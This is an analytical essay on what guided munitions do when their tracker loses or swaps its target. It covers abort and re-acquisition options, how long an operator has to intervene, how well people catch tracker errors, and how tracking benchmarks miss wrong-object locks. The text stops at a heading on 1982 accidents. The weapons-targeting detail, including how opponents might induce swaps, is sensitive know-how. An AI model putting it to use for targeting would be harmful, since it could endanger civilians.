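An aircraft's laser spot tracker shows its crew where it has locked. The crew can compare this location with a spoken description of the target or with a smoke marker, and the manual tells crews never to rely on the tracker alone. This check works best before release. The 1985 pamphlet suggested that an operator who saw a bomb heading the wrong way might prevent a mishap by turning off the laser. By 1999 the advice was that turning off the laser after release won't ensure the safety of friendly troops, because the weapon keeps flying.

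Unlike a person who has lost a video link, the operator can still change the target in flight. If the marked vehicle drives out of sight, the manual allows the operator to move the spot to another target close by, though it warns that this raises the risk of failure. The seeker receives the same signal whether the operator moved the beam on purpose or let it slip. To tell which had happened, an investigator would need a recording from the operator's sight or the operator's own account.

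## What a munition does after it loses its lock

A weapon that loses its lock in flight keeps moving, so its designers and crew must decide beforehand what it will do next. The table lists five possible responses.

| Response | What it needs | Whom it endangers | What the operator has chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the last known point | An estimate of its own motion | Anyone who has since moved there | A place |
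| Search for the same object | Time, and details that identify the target | People in or near a lookalike | The object, if the match is right |
| Accept the best match of the same class | A seeker that recognises the class | People in any such object nearby | A class and an area |
| Circle and ask the operator | A link, fuel and time | A crew that stays exposed for longer | The object, through a second designation |
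| Abort | Room to turn, or a way to self-destruct | People where the munition or its fragments land | No strike |

All five responses begin only when the weapon detects that it has lost its lock. After a track swap, it still registers a lock, so it flies on into the wrong object unless a person intervenes.

### Flying on without the target

Continuing to the last known point suits a target that can't move, such as a bunker. But a truck driving at 10 metres a second is 30 metres away three seconds after the lock fails, and the weapon hits whatever is now at that point. A weapon with only a camera may have no point to fly to, because a picture gives a direction but no distance. If it holds its last direction, where it lands depends on the angle of its dive. If it was aiming 1.5 metres up the side of a truck that has since driven off, a 45-degree dive takes it to the ground 1.5 metres beyond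 the old aim point. A 10-degree dive takes it 8.5 metres beyond, far enough that it may hit the next vehicle first.

A munition that searches for its original target runs the risk already worked out for smoke, where each additional lookalike raised the share of wrong locks. One that accepts any object of the right class doesn't need to find the original. Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile with a radar seeker, can work this way from the start of its search. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, it has two modes. In direct mode, the pilot designates a target before release. In indirect mode, used for targets the crew can't see, the missile searches a preset "kill box" for vehicles and strikes one that its software recognises.

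*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006) describes how a crew can divide a column among a salvo of Brimstone missiles, with each missile attacking a vehicle according to the vehicle's position in the line. The crew has chosen an area and a kind of vehicle, but no particular one. If the software mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle, the term "wrong-object strike" hardly fits, because nobody designated an object.

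In RAF trials in 2005, 21 of 22 missiles hit. With so few firings, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 77 to nearly 100 percent. Mulholland doesn't report whether anything other than valid targets was in the search areas, so the trials provide little evidence of how often the missile would pick something else.

### Three ways to abort

Before launch, a Brimstone missile receives the target's position, the points at which to start and stop searching, and a point at which to destroy itself if it finds no valid target. The crew can set the self-destruct point, and their choice determines who the fragments might hit. Mulholland listed a data link among future improvements, so the 2006 missile presumably had none and could not be called off after launch.

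According to the U.S. Air Force's *AGM-65 Maverick* (2020), if the laser-guided version of the US Maverick missile loses the designator's signal after launch, it flies up and over the target, and a safety feature keeps the warhead from detonating fully. This spares the target area but leaves a dud 300-pound warhead somewhere beyond it, which endangers anyone who comes across it later.

The missile climbs when it receives no laser light, which doesn't help if the light comes from the wrong place. If the spot has jumped from a truck to the wall behind it, the seeker still receives a reflection and nothing triggers a climb. An operator who saw the error could presumably cause the overflight by switching off the laser, although the 1999 manual warned that this does not guarantee the safety of friendly troops.

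A missile can also crash at a place chosen for the purpose. Storm Shadow, a European cruise missile, uses a heat camera to look for its target at the end of its flight. If it can't find the target and the risk to bystanders is high, it can fly to a crash point, according to Military Wiki. Volunteers write that site, so it is a weaker source than an official page. Planners need to know of a suitable empty place within the missile's remaining range, which is easier for a fixed target they have studied than for a truck found ten minutes ago.

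### Circling and asking again

*Loitering munitions* are drones that can circle over an area before attacking. Some can fly back for recovery if they have enough fuel, which leaves no dud near the target but brings a live warhead back to the crew. Their makers also advertise a *wave-off*, in which the operator breaks off an attack and the munition goes back to circling.

AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade 600, claims that an operator can abort an attack "at any time" and then attack the same target or another, according to ASDNews' *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (2020). Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) also advertises an abort capability, under a remote operator's supervision, for its Harop munition in *HAROP* (2025). iHLS's *Loitering Munition* adds that the operator can return Harop to circling and restart the attack later. Janes reported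 that IAI claimed "control up to the last moment" for the smaller Mini Harpy. The blog Weapons and Warfare presents the "abort and circle" function of IAI's Green Dragon munition as a protection against mistaken targeting.

If it works as advertised, this response preserves the operator's choice better than the other four, because a person looks and designates again. Some munitions can fly long enough to allow this. IAI gives Harop an endurance of nine hours, and Green Dragon can reportedly circle for an hour and a half. A small battery-powered attack drone usually has only minutes, and may not have enough charge left to climb away and return.

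The claims need qualifying when the link is poor. AeroVironment also advertises on-board detection and tracking for places with degraded communications, where a munition can keep tracking a target but may not receive a wave-off command. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) found that makers present most loitering munitions as having a two-way data link, an operator who authorises each strike and a way to stop it. Drawing on a catalogue of 24 such weapons and three case studies of wars, it argues that more automation may leave people with control that is "more nominal than meaningful". It also acknowledges that gaps in the public data limit what outsiders can establish about the quality of that control.

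### Under seven seconds

Even over a perfect link, "at any time" can't include the last moments of a dive, because the munition needs time to turn away. Let $d$ be the distance left and $v$ the speed. The time a person has to notice an error, decide and act is

$$t_{\text{person}} = \frac{d}{v} - t_{\text{delay}} - t_{\text{turn}}$$

Here $t_{\text{delay}}$ is the video's delay in reaching the operator plus the command's delay in returning, and $t_{\text{turn}}$ is the time the munition needs to turn enough to miss the object. At 30 metres a second, the munition covers the last 200 metres in 6.7 seconds. If the two delays total half a second and the munition takes one second to shift its path by 5 metres, at a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the operator has 5.2 seconds to act. If the swap happens at 100 metres, the operator has 1.8 seconds, and at 50 metres only 0.2.

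Research on partly self-driving cars gives a rough idea of how long people need to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed studies of drivers resuming control at the car's request. Across 520 cases from earlier experiments, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after the request to first steer or brake deliberately, though averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Adding the 1.5 seconds for delay and turning gives 4.2 seconds, or 127 metres of flight. Even with an alarm, an operator as quick as the average driver in those experiments would be too late for any swap closer than that. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car makers, the average was 1.14 seconds, which would reduce the distance to about 80 metres. Both distances double for a weapon flying twice as fast.

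Average response times don't show how slow some responses are, and crowded scenes produce more slow ones. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues include, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds to respond on an empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, where the standard deviation was 1.17 seconds. If the dense-traffic times followed a bell curve, about 8 percent of drivers would need more than the 5.2 seconds available at 200 metres, and about half would need more than the 3.5 seconds available at 150 metres. Measured times include more very slow responses than a bell curve predicts, so the 8 percent figure is probably too low. Drivers respond faster under tight deadlines, but their responses are worse.

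An operator gets no alert when the tracker swaps one truck for another, and has to notice that the truck in the box has changed. The swap is harder to see at long range, when the operator has more time. At 400 metres, a similar truck 10 metres to the side of the target is 1.4 degrees away. In a camera with 32 pixels per degree, the box would move 46 pixels, with 13 seconds left. At 100 metres the same swap moves the box about 180 pixels and makes the whole picture swing, but the operator has less than two seconds left.

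### How well people catch a tracker's errors

The closest study of people checking a tracker for swaps is *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability* (McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula, 1998). In it, eight people followed up to eight targets, such as ships, on a simulated tactical display that refreshed every 40 seconds. They could update a target's position by hand or assign the target to an automatic tracker, which looked for the most likely new signal near the last position. When two targets passed close together, the tracker or the person sometimes swapped them.

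The researchers varied the tracker's reliability. People and tracker together kept up with 66 percent of the targets when the tracker couldn't follow anything that moved, and 92 percent when it was most reliable. Swaps didn't become rarer, because people made fewer by hand but the tracker made more, and people left those uncorrected. In the scenario with the clearest close passes, swaps by the tracker rose between its lowest working reliability and its highest, from 1.3 to 10.9 percent among the four people who relied on it most and from 0.2 to 2.3 percent among the other four.

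These people had help that a drone operator wouldn't have. A window on the screen showed the tracker's score, a swap often left a strange bend in the target's plotted path, and with the most reliable tracker they finished their work in less than half of the 40 seconds. McFadden and colleagues attributed the uncorrected swaps mainly to people not monitoring a tracker that seemed reliable. The researchers counted every update after a swap as an error, although the tracker appeared to the person at the screen to be working well.

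The groups were small, and the researchers formed them after seeing how much each person used the tracker. In a second experiment, with 20 people and few close passes, swaps were minimal. An operator with a single target also has more attention to spare than a person with eight. But people in the first experiment had about 20 seconds to notice the swaps they missed, while the operator in the example above has five.

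A tracking box on the screen may make an error harder to see. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) examines how people search for objects when a headset gives them automatic cues, some of them wrong. When an arrow or a small map pointed to the wrong place, the error rate was about 92 percent, and the paper attributes most of those errors to people simply following the cue. Wrong icons led people to examine the object more carefully. The error rate with them was about 60 percent, and the paper attributes only half of those errors to following the cue. A tracking box resembles the arrow because it marks a place, but an operator has already seen and chosen the target, which should make a wrong box easier to reject than a wrong arrow in a search.

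People who follow an object themselves do better. *Global Instance Tracking* (2022) reports an experiment that recorded where 15 people looked as they followed a target in test videos. In some cases, they found the right object immediately after a change of scene, while the algorithm drifted to a similar one. In another, the algorithm stayed on an obstacle after the target had come out from behind it. In some extreme scenes, both people and algorithms failed. These are selected examples, and nobody in the experiment was checking a tracker's answer. They suggest that people can often tell the target from another object, provided they are still following the target and not just the tracker's box.

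It is doubtful that people keep watching that closely. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who supervise highly reliable systems become less attentive and less able to detect errors and take over. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a driving study in which 75 percent of participants failed to keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning, and another in which even drivers who were watching the road left their lane. A final dive lasts seconds, so boredom is less of a danger than on a motorway, but an operator who has seen the box hold through twenty earlier attacks may have stopped checking it.

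In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for what they call silent failures, in which a car misses a hazard and gives no warning. In a simulator, 48 drivers saw either an ordinary view, outlines around everything the car had detected, its planned path, or both. The outlines did most to improve the drivers' awareness of the situation, and the planned path did most to improve their trust. A driver who saw the outlines could tell that the car had missed a pedestrian because the pedestrian had no outline. An operator would not have that clue after a weapon's tracker switched to the wrong truck, because that truck would be outlined too. The operator would need something to compare it with, such as the picture of the target as first marked.

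### An alarm for the operator

Software could watch the tracker and warn the operator. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) treats the problem as a series of bets against the claim that tracking is going well. A simple version of such a test keeps a running value $X_t$, which starts at 1:

$$X_t = X_{t-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,(m - M_t)\bigr)$$

$M_t$ measures the quality of tracking in frame $t$, $m$ is the lowest acceptable average, and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. If the quality stays at $m$ or better on average, $X$ has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm set at 20 rarely sounds when tracking is acceptable. With $m = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, if the quality falls to 0.2, each frame multiplies $X$ by 1.3, and $X$ passes 20 after 12 frames, or 0.4 seconds at 30 frames a second. A munition moving at 30 metres a second covers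 12 metres in that time. The alarm comes later if good tracking has first pushed $X$ below 1, which is one reason to adjust the bets as the video runs.

In the paper's traffic video, a motorcycle hides the tracked car, the quality measures drop as the tracker loses its target, and the test detects the failure. The test succeeds only partly in a video of sheep, where fast movement causes the drift. The most direct quality measure compares the tracker's box with the true one, which a weapon doesn't have. The alternatives rely on the tracker's own confidence, so they can detect a loss that lowers it. But a clean swap to a similar truck may barely change the confidence, leaving both the operator and the software without a warning.

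### Aborting against looking again

The military case for aborting is strongest near one's own troops, where a wrong lock could kill them. A wrong strike also uses up the munition, shows the enemy that an attack is under way and leaves the target intact. If the munition can circle, aborting may delay the attack by no more than a few minutes.

One reason for a munition to try to re-acquire a lost target is that many interruptions are short. In Lukežič and colleagues' long-term benchmark, targets disappeared for about 40 frames on average, or 1.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. A munition that aborted at the first loss would give up on many targets that were about to reappear, and a puff of smoke would be enough to defeat it. A target such as a rocket launcher may also fire or leave before anyone can attack again.

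Asking the operator again also adds to the crew's work and risk. The U.S. Air Force stresses that a pilot can fire a Maverick and immediately take evasive action while the missile guides itself. The RAF's requirements for Brimstone included a minimal workload for the crew and several kills in one pass. Mulholland quotes Air Chief Marshal Sir Jock Stirrup's claim that one aircraft with Brimstone could destroy a dozen tanks, whereas destroying a single tank had once taken 21 aircraft. A crew that had to stay and confirm each lock would lose much of that advantage and spend longer within reach of air defences.

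Aborting an attack can also harm people. Duds can injure civilians long after the fighting has moved on, and the enemy can reuse the explosive. Self-destruction avoids most of this, but fragments still fall on whatever lies below.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides part. Let $V$ be the value of hitting the designated object, $H$ the harm of hitting another one, and $A$ the value of aborting, which is positive if the munition can try again and negative if it leaves a dangerous dud. If $p$ is the probability that the new lock is on the right object, accepting it beats aborting when

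$$pV - (1-p)H > A, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{H + A}{V + H}$$

Suppose hitting the designated target has value $V = 1$, hitting the wrong object does harm $H = 3$, and aborting has value $A = 0$. The new lock then has to be right more than 75 percent of the time to justify an attack. If the munition can circle and try again, and that chance is worth $A = 0.5$, the requirement rises to 87.5 percent. If aborting leaves a dud and $A = -0.2$, it falls to 70 percent.

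No one can give a life an exact value, and the munition doesn't measure $p$, since a matching score doesn't show how many lookalikes are nearby. But the formula shows why people who agree about the technology can disagree about the rule. In an armoured column in open country, the vehicle next to the target is also a target, so $H$ is negative and almost any match is worth accepting. On a road where the similar truck may be carrying refugees, $H$ might be 50 times $V$, and with $A = 0$ the new lock would have to be right more than 98 percent of the time to be worth accepting. Even the stricter of the two hypothetical matchers in the smoke example was right only 92 percent of the time with a single lookalike nearby.

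## What tracking benchmarks measure and what they miss

Tracking benchmarks are collections of videos in which people have marked the target's true position, so that researchers can score many trackers on the same frames. Most of the scores are averages over a whole video, but a weapon hits whatever its tracker is following at the end. These averages don't directly measure the chance that a new lock is on the right object, and whether a munition should accept the lock depends on that chance.

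### Overlap and the scores built on it

Nearly every score starts from the overlap in one frame between the region the tracker reports, $R$, and the true region, $R^{*}$:

$$o = \frac{|R \cap R^{*}|}{|R \cup R^{*}|}$$

Overlap is the number of pixels shared by the tracker's region and the true region, divided by the number covered by at least one of them. It is 1 when the regions coincide and 0 when they share no pixels. Small errors lower it quickly. If a 10-by-10-pixel box is one pixel too far right and one pixel too low, the overlap is 81/119, or 0.68.

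A *success curve* shows the share of a video's $N$ frames in which the overlap exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$S(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} [\,o_n > \theta\,]$$

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A frame with an overlap of 0.8 is a success at every threshold below 0.8, so the area under the curve is the average overlap. Papers usually report that area, or the *success rate* at a single threshold.

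"Precision" has two meanings. In most papers on box trackers, it is the share of frames in which the centre of the reported box lies within a set distance of the true centre. In the long-term tests described for smoke, it is the average overlap over the frames in which the tracker reports a position. The F-score combines this second kind of precision with recall.

The best-known yearly contest, VOT, has used a common set of measures since 2023, when its organisers merged short and long videos, and single and multiple targets, into one challenge called VOTS. *The First Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2023 Challenge Results* (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, 2023) defines the main score, *quality*, as the average overlap, computed for each target, then each video, then the whole set, so that long videos don't dominate. When the target is out of view, a tracker gets an overlap of 1 for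 reporting it absent and 0 for marking any region.

Accuracy and robustness, the other two scores reported for DiDi, count any overlap at all as successful tracking. The remaining frames with a visible target fall into two groups. With $N_v$ frames in which the target is visible, of which the tracker is on the target in $N_{\text{on}}$, on something else in $N_{\text{off}}$, and reports no target in $N_{\text{none}}$,

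$$\frac{N_{\text{on}}}{N_v} + \frac{N_{\text{off}}}{N_v} + \frac{N_{\text{none}}}{N_v} = 1$$

In the 2023 results, M-VOSTracker was on the target in 75.7 percent of the frames where the target was visible, and DropTrackSamb in 75.6 percent. This share is the *robustness*. M-VOSTracker wrongly reported the target as absent in 15.9 percent of these frames (the *not-reported error*) and was on something else in 8.4 percent (the *drift-rate error*). For DropTrackSamb, the figures were 1.3 and 23.1 percent. A weapon using DropTrackSamb would have been steering at something else in almost three times as many frames, although the two trackers' robustness is practically the same.

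Even the drift-rate error doesn't count swaps separately, because under the VOTS rules a slide onto the background and a jump to another object count as the same failure. "Any overlap" is also a lenient test when a tracker reports boxes. In the earlier example of trucks 10 pixels wide, a box on a truck 6 pixels to the side would have an overlap of 0.25 with the correct truck's box and count as successful tracking.

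### Two trackers with the same average

Take a video of 1,000 frames in which the target is always visible. Tracker A overlaps the target at 0.8 for 900 frames, then jumps to a similar truck and stays there. Tracker B also overlaps it at 0.8, but follows the similar truck from frame 451 to frame 550 before returning to the target and holding it to the end. Each has an average overlap of

$$\frac{900 \times 0.8 + 100 \times 0}{1000} = 0.72$$

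The two trackers also have identical success curves, accuracy, robustness and drift-rate error, because none of these measures depends on the order of the frames. Yet a weapon with tracker B hits the designated truck, while one with tracker A hits the other truck.

A and B get different F-scores only if B behaves differently in the gap. If B reports the target as absent for those 100 frames, its precision rises to 0.80 and its F-score to 0.76, while A's F-score stays at 0.72.

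Some measures depend on the order of events. *Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (Borne, Notin and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for drones that can't restart a tracker after it fails. The research comes from the French-German Research Institute of Saint-Louis and universities in both countries, with money from the French defence ministry's innovation agency. The measure, *normalised time to failure*, is the number of frames before the overlap first drops to zero, divided by the length of the video. Tracker A scores 0.90 and tracker B 0.45. The measure is useful for judging how long a lock holds without help, but here it gives the higher score to tracker A, which ends on the wrong truck.

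### The same two trackers among many objects

Multi-object tracking research has measures for identity. Suppose the software tracks both trucks, and the two tracks exchange trucks at each swap. Tracker A then makes two identity switches, one for each truck, and tracker B makes four, because its tracks also change back.

*IDF1* pairs each real object with the one track that fits it best over the whole video. Call the frames in which a pair agrees IDTP, the track's other frames IDFP and the object's other frames IDFN:

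$$\mathrm{IDF1} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IDTP}}{2\,\mathrm{IDTP} + \mathrm{IDFP} + \mathrm{IDFN}}$$

Each tracker has 900 agreeing frames for each truck, so IDTP is 1,800, IDFP and IDFN are 200 each, and IDF1 is 0.90 for both trackers.

*HOTA* combines how well the software finds objects with how consistently it numbers them. At a given overlap threshold $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\mathrm{DetA} \cdot \mathrm{AssA}}, \qquad \mathrm{DetA} = \frac{\mathrm{TP}}{\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FN} + \mathrm{FP}}$$

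TP is the number of correct detections across all frames, FN the number of missed objects, and FP the number of false detections. AssA is the average, over all correct detections, of a ratio that compares the detection's track with the real object across the whole video. The ratio is the number of frames in which the two match, divided by the sum of those frames, the track's other frames and the object's other frames. The final HOTA score is the average over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.

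At a threshold that the boxes pass, DetA is 1. Nine tenths of the finds belong to a long pairing, with 900 shared frames and 100 others each for the track and the object. One tenth belong to a short pairing, with 100 shared frames and 900 others each. So

$$\mathrm{AssA} = 0.9 \cdot \frac{900}{1100} + 0.1 \cdot \frac{100}{1900} \approx 0.74$$

and HOTA is about 0.86, again for both trackers.

| Measure | Tracker A | Tracker B |
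|---|---|---|
| Average overlap | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F-score, if B reports absence in the gap | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Normalised time to failure | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Identity switches (fewer is better) | 2 | 4 |
| IDF1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| HOTA at one threshold | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Object followed at frame 1,000 | The other truck | The designated truck |

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

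The 2025 VOTS challenge drew 32 submissions and added a real-time contest (Kristan, Matas and colleagues, *The Third Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2025 Challenge Results*, 2025). Čížek and colleagues report that 92 percent of the trackers submitted to the 2026 edition derived from the SAM family of models. They ran their own tracker, SAM3RL, and the unmodified SAM3 on both editions and on an older long-term test, but these results are not part of the official ranking.

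| Test | Score | SAM3 | SAM3RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOTS2026 | Quality | 66.4 | 70.0 |
| VOTS2025 | Quality | 73.4 | 76.9 |
| VOTS2025, real-time | Quality | 69.1 | 75.1 |
| VOT long-term 2022 | F-score | 62.8 | 68.3 |

When a tracker's quality score is 70 out of 100, the missing 30 points combine loose outlines, false reports that the target is absent, failures to notice that it is absent, drift, and swaps to another object. The share of locks on the wrong object therefore can't be read from the score as 30 percent.

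SAM3 and SAM3RL use the same network, but the scores also depend on how the software runs it. One of SAM3's own settings, which spaces out the stored frames, lowered its VOTS2026 quality to 55.5, so the same network scored from 55.5 to 70.0 on the same videos. Čížek and colleagues also found a timing bug in SAM3's original video software that had affected one of the long-term tests most. An army that bought a tracker because of its published score would need to know that the network came with the same software used in the test.

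Harder scenes lower the scores further. MOSEv2 is a collection of 5,024 videos with an average of 13.6 similar distractors per target, according to *Pseudo-Label Enhanced Cascaded Framework* (2025), and about half of its targets cover less than 1 percent of the picture. SAM3 scored 59.8 on MOSEv2 and 82.9 to 88.7 on three other collections that use a similar but not identical measure. Five sets of hand-written memory rules developed for SAM2 all did worse than plain SAM3 on MOSEv2, although most had helped on at least some of the tracking tests.

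For many objects seen from the air, the most relevant recent test is DynUAV, which Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*. They flew a small consumer drone at 80 to 120 metres and deliberately panned, circled, zoomed, and flew in toward the scene and away from it. The result is 42 videos with 1.7 million marked boxes. They tested 11 trackers on seven of the videos, giving all of them the same type of detector. Six of the 11 show the range:

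| Tracker | HOTA | IDF1 | MOTA | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackTrack | 62.7 | 74.8 | 67.0 | 256 |
| AdapTrack | 62.3 | 73.3 | 68.0 | 583 |
| DiffMOT | 61.2 | 71.7 | 67.3 | 430 |
| StrongSORT | 60.9 | 71.2 | 68.2 | 1,394 |
| ByteTrack | 53.6 | 60.8 | 63.0 | 3,136 |
| U2MOT | 51.5 | 58.9 | 55.2 | 6,452 |

MOTA, an older overall score, subtracts every kind of error from 1 in proportion to the number of true boxes, GT:

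$$\mathrm{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{FN} + \mathrm{FP} + \text{identity switches}}{\mathrm{GT}}$$

MOTA hardly registers identity switches. The published counts imply about 263,000 true boxes in the test videos, so ByteTrack's 3,136 switches lower its score by only 1.2 points. StrongSORT has the best MOTA of all 11 trackers, even though it makes more than five times as many switches as TrackTrack. TrackTrack ranks first on HOTA and IDF1, which fits its switch count better.

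The switches were most frequent in a video of an overpass and one of a campus entrance, which combine abrupt camera motion, long occlusions and small objects. Ye and colleagues found that switches happen mainly because trackers fail to recognise an object after a long occlusion or lose its track when the viewpoint changes sharply.

A further test measured how much of the problem comes from the camera by adding a step that estimates the camera's movement and cancels it before matching. TrackTrack's switches fell from 439 to 256 and AdapTrack's from 1,123 to 583, with the largest drops in the videos with the most violent camera movement. U2MOT's fell only from 6,731 to 6,452. Camera motion therefore accounts for a large part of the switches in some trackers and a small part in others. Even with the added step, the best tracker made 256 switches across seven videos. As with the earlier traffic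 videos, these counts can't be turned into a rate per lock.

### From a test video to an attack

In a recorded video, the camera's movement doesn't depend on the tracker. Borne and colleagues point out that if the camera operator kept the target in the picture, a lost tracker whose search area wanders can find the target again by chance, which raises its score. An attacking weapon has no such operator. It steers toward whatever it has locked onto, so after a swap it turns toward the wrong truck and has less and less room to turn back. Tracker B's recovery at frame 551 would be harder to achieve in flight than on a recording.

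The image also changes as a weapon approaches its target, in ways that most test videos don't show. DynUAV includes flights toward the scene, but only at 80 metres or more above the ground. At roughly 80 metres, a weapon diving at 30 metres a second would have less than three seconds left. The dataset therefore mostly lacks the target's rapid growth in the image during those seconds.

Of the differences between benchmarks and real use, processing speed has been measured best. Researchers usually give a tracker unlimited time to process each frame. The real-time VOTS contest delivers 20 frames a second and keeps the previous answer if the new one is late, which lowered SAM3's score by 4.3 points. A tracker on a fast enough computer never falls behind, so the result is weak evidence of how well a tracker would keep up on a small drone.

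Borne and colleagues imitated a slow processor instead. Their test updates the tracker 10 times a second on video of 30 frames a second, and delivers each answer late. They ran it on UAV123, a common set of drone videos, after adding artificial obstacles that drift across the target. Then they ran the same trackers on an actual embedded computer, an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin. For OSTrack, one of the two trackers they tested, the results were:

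| How they tested OSTrack | Frames with enough overlap | Time before first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame, no delay | 75.9% | 72.7% of the video |
| Imitated slow processor | 57.9% | 50.9% |
| Embedded computer | 58.6% | 51.0% |

In videos with fast movement, the simulated slow version of OSTrack held its target for an average of only 16.1 percent of the video before the first failure, compared with 43.4 percent in videos with occlusion and 60.6 percent in videos with distractors. This suggests fast motion is a bigger problem than lookalikes for a slow tracker on a fast-moving drone. However, failures in the fast-movement videos can also involve lookalikes, since the tracker is more likely to switch to the wrong object once the target has jumped out of the search area.

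Borne and colleagues then combined the tracker with a filter that predicts the target's motion and corrects for the camera's. On a server with the delay simulated, the time before the first failure rose from 50.9 to 60.0 percent. On the embedded computer, a Jetson, it rose from 51.0 to 51.3 percent, a negligible gain. They attribute this to delays in passing data between parts of the software, an engineering problem they expect to reduce. So far the filter has helped substantially only on the server, and the Jetson is more powerful than the computers the cheapest attack drones are likely to carry.

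There is less evidence on the remaining differences. DynUAV contains night scenes but no extreme weather, because flight safety rules prevented filming in it. The artificial obstacles on UAV123 are rectangles, ellipses and irregular blobs of varying transparency. The faint ones crudely imitate smoke, but they cross the picture and leave, whereas smoke can stay over a road for minutes. A cheap camera also adds noise, blur and broken frames that a good consumer drone mostly avoids.

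People in the benchmark videos ignore the camera and go where they were going anyway, while a crew that hears a drone may stop under trees or park among similar vehicles. Researchers have also deliberately made trackers swap targets. Failure rates measured on these videos may therefore underestimate how often a tracker fails against an opponent who is trying to make it fail.

Benchmark scores can also be too pessimistic about easy attacks. The VOTS organisers chose situations that are difficult for modern trackers, and their 2023 videos average about 2,000 frames, more than a minute at 30 frames a second. An eight-second lock on a lone vehicle in a field has far fewer chances to go wrong. Scores can still be too optimistic about hard attacks, and the size of either error is unknown.

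### Military and thermal video

Some datasets are closer to military use. VTUAV pairs ordinary and thermal video taken from drones, and M3OT combines data from several drones and more than one kind of sensor. In 2025, members of the Saint-Louis group published a military aerial dataset with paired colour and thermal video, along with a benchmark and a tracking program.

Borne and colleagues ran the most realistic test of processing delay on UAV123 and the ordinary-camera part of VTUAV, both of which show civilian scenes. Their figures therefore measure how trackers on slow processors follow pedestrians and cars in daylight colour, and don't show how the same trackers would do on two army trucks in a thermal image.

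VTUAV also has labels only on every tenth frame. Slowing OSTrack to 10 updates a second lowered its success rate by 18.9 points on plain UAV123, which has labels on every frame, but by only 1.4 points on VTUAV. Borne and colleagues think the sparse labels are the likely reason for the difference. A swap that starts and ends between two labelled frames doesn't affect the score, but one that lasts until impact would still lower it.

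Armies and manufacturers presumably test their own seekers on military targets, but the results rarely become public, so outsiders have to reason from civilian video.

### Counting where the lock ends

A measure that fits a weapon would treat each lock as one trial, from the designation to the moment of impact, and record what the tracker is following at the end. Over $M$ trials,

$$P_{\text{right}} = \frac{M_{\text{right}}}{M}, \qquad P_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{M_{\text{wrong}}}{M}, \qquad P_{\text{none}} = \frac{M_{\text{none}}}{M}$$

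The three add up to 1. $P_{\text{none}}$ is counted separately because a weapon that reports losing its target can still abort or circle. A person would have to judge whether the final object is the designated one, because overlap is a poor guide in the last frames. A box around only the cab of the right truck may have a low overlap but will still lead the weapon to that truck. Tracker A counts as wrong and tracker B as right.

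The trial has to end when an approach ends, because the stopping point can change the result. If the 1,000-frame video had stopped at frame 500, A would have been on the designated truck and B on the other. Benchmark videos stop wherever someone stopped filming, so the last frame of an existing benchmark would not give $P_{\text{right}}$ for a weapon.

The anchor-based method of VOT2020, which Videnović and colleagues describe, gets more trials from limited footage by starting each tracker from several points within each of 60 videos. A test for weapons could similarly start locks at several distances in the same recorded approach. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) gives trackers the true positions of objects, then removes stretches of them and shifts the boxes by controlled amounts, from mild to severe, to see how HOTA changes as the input gets worse. Measuring $P_{\text{right}}$ in the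 same way would show how much occlusion it takes before a lock tends to end on something else.

If a tracker never ends on the wrong object in $M$ independent trials, the true rate of that error is below about $3/M$ with 95 percent confidence. A claim that the rate is below 1 percent therefore needs about 300 error-free trials for each kind of scene. The whole VOTS2023 set has 341 targets, many of which share a video and so aren't independent.

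Mean time between failures, which researchers proposed for tracking in 2016, is a relative of this measure and easier to estimate, because one long video can contain many failures. If failures came at random with an average of $T$ seconds between them, the chance of getting through a lock of $t$ seconds without one would be

$$P = e^{-t/T}$$

If failures came at random and averaged one a minute, a 10-second lock would have an 85 percent chance of lasting without a failure, and a 30-second lock 61 percent. In practice, failures cluster in smoke, in traffic and during hard manoeuvres, so an average over calm video is misleading for an attack through a convoy. The formula also treats any failure as final. Trackers A and B have the same failure rate, one in 1,000 frames, and only a record of the last object each one followed shows which would have hit the designated truck.

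## Investigated accidents in which a weapon struck another object

Militaries seldom publish what a weapon was tracking when it hit. But governments had to explain a few accidents that killed airliner passengers, seamen or hospital patients, or brought down a friendly aircraft.

In all but one of the accidents below, the weapon relied on radar to find or follow its target. A radar seeker steers toward reflected radio waves. An *active* seeker carries its own transmitter, while a *semi-active* one needs a separate radar to illuminate the target, much as a designator does with a laser. The accidents show that a weapon can kill people when it re-acquires the wrong object, but they are little help in estimating how often a camera's lock goes wrong. They can't be used to calculate a rate even for radar, because nobody holds an inquiry when a missile loses its target and falls into the sea.

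### The Exocets and the Atlantic Conveyor, 1982

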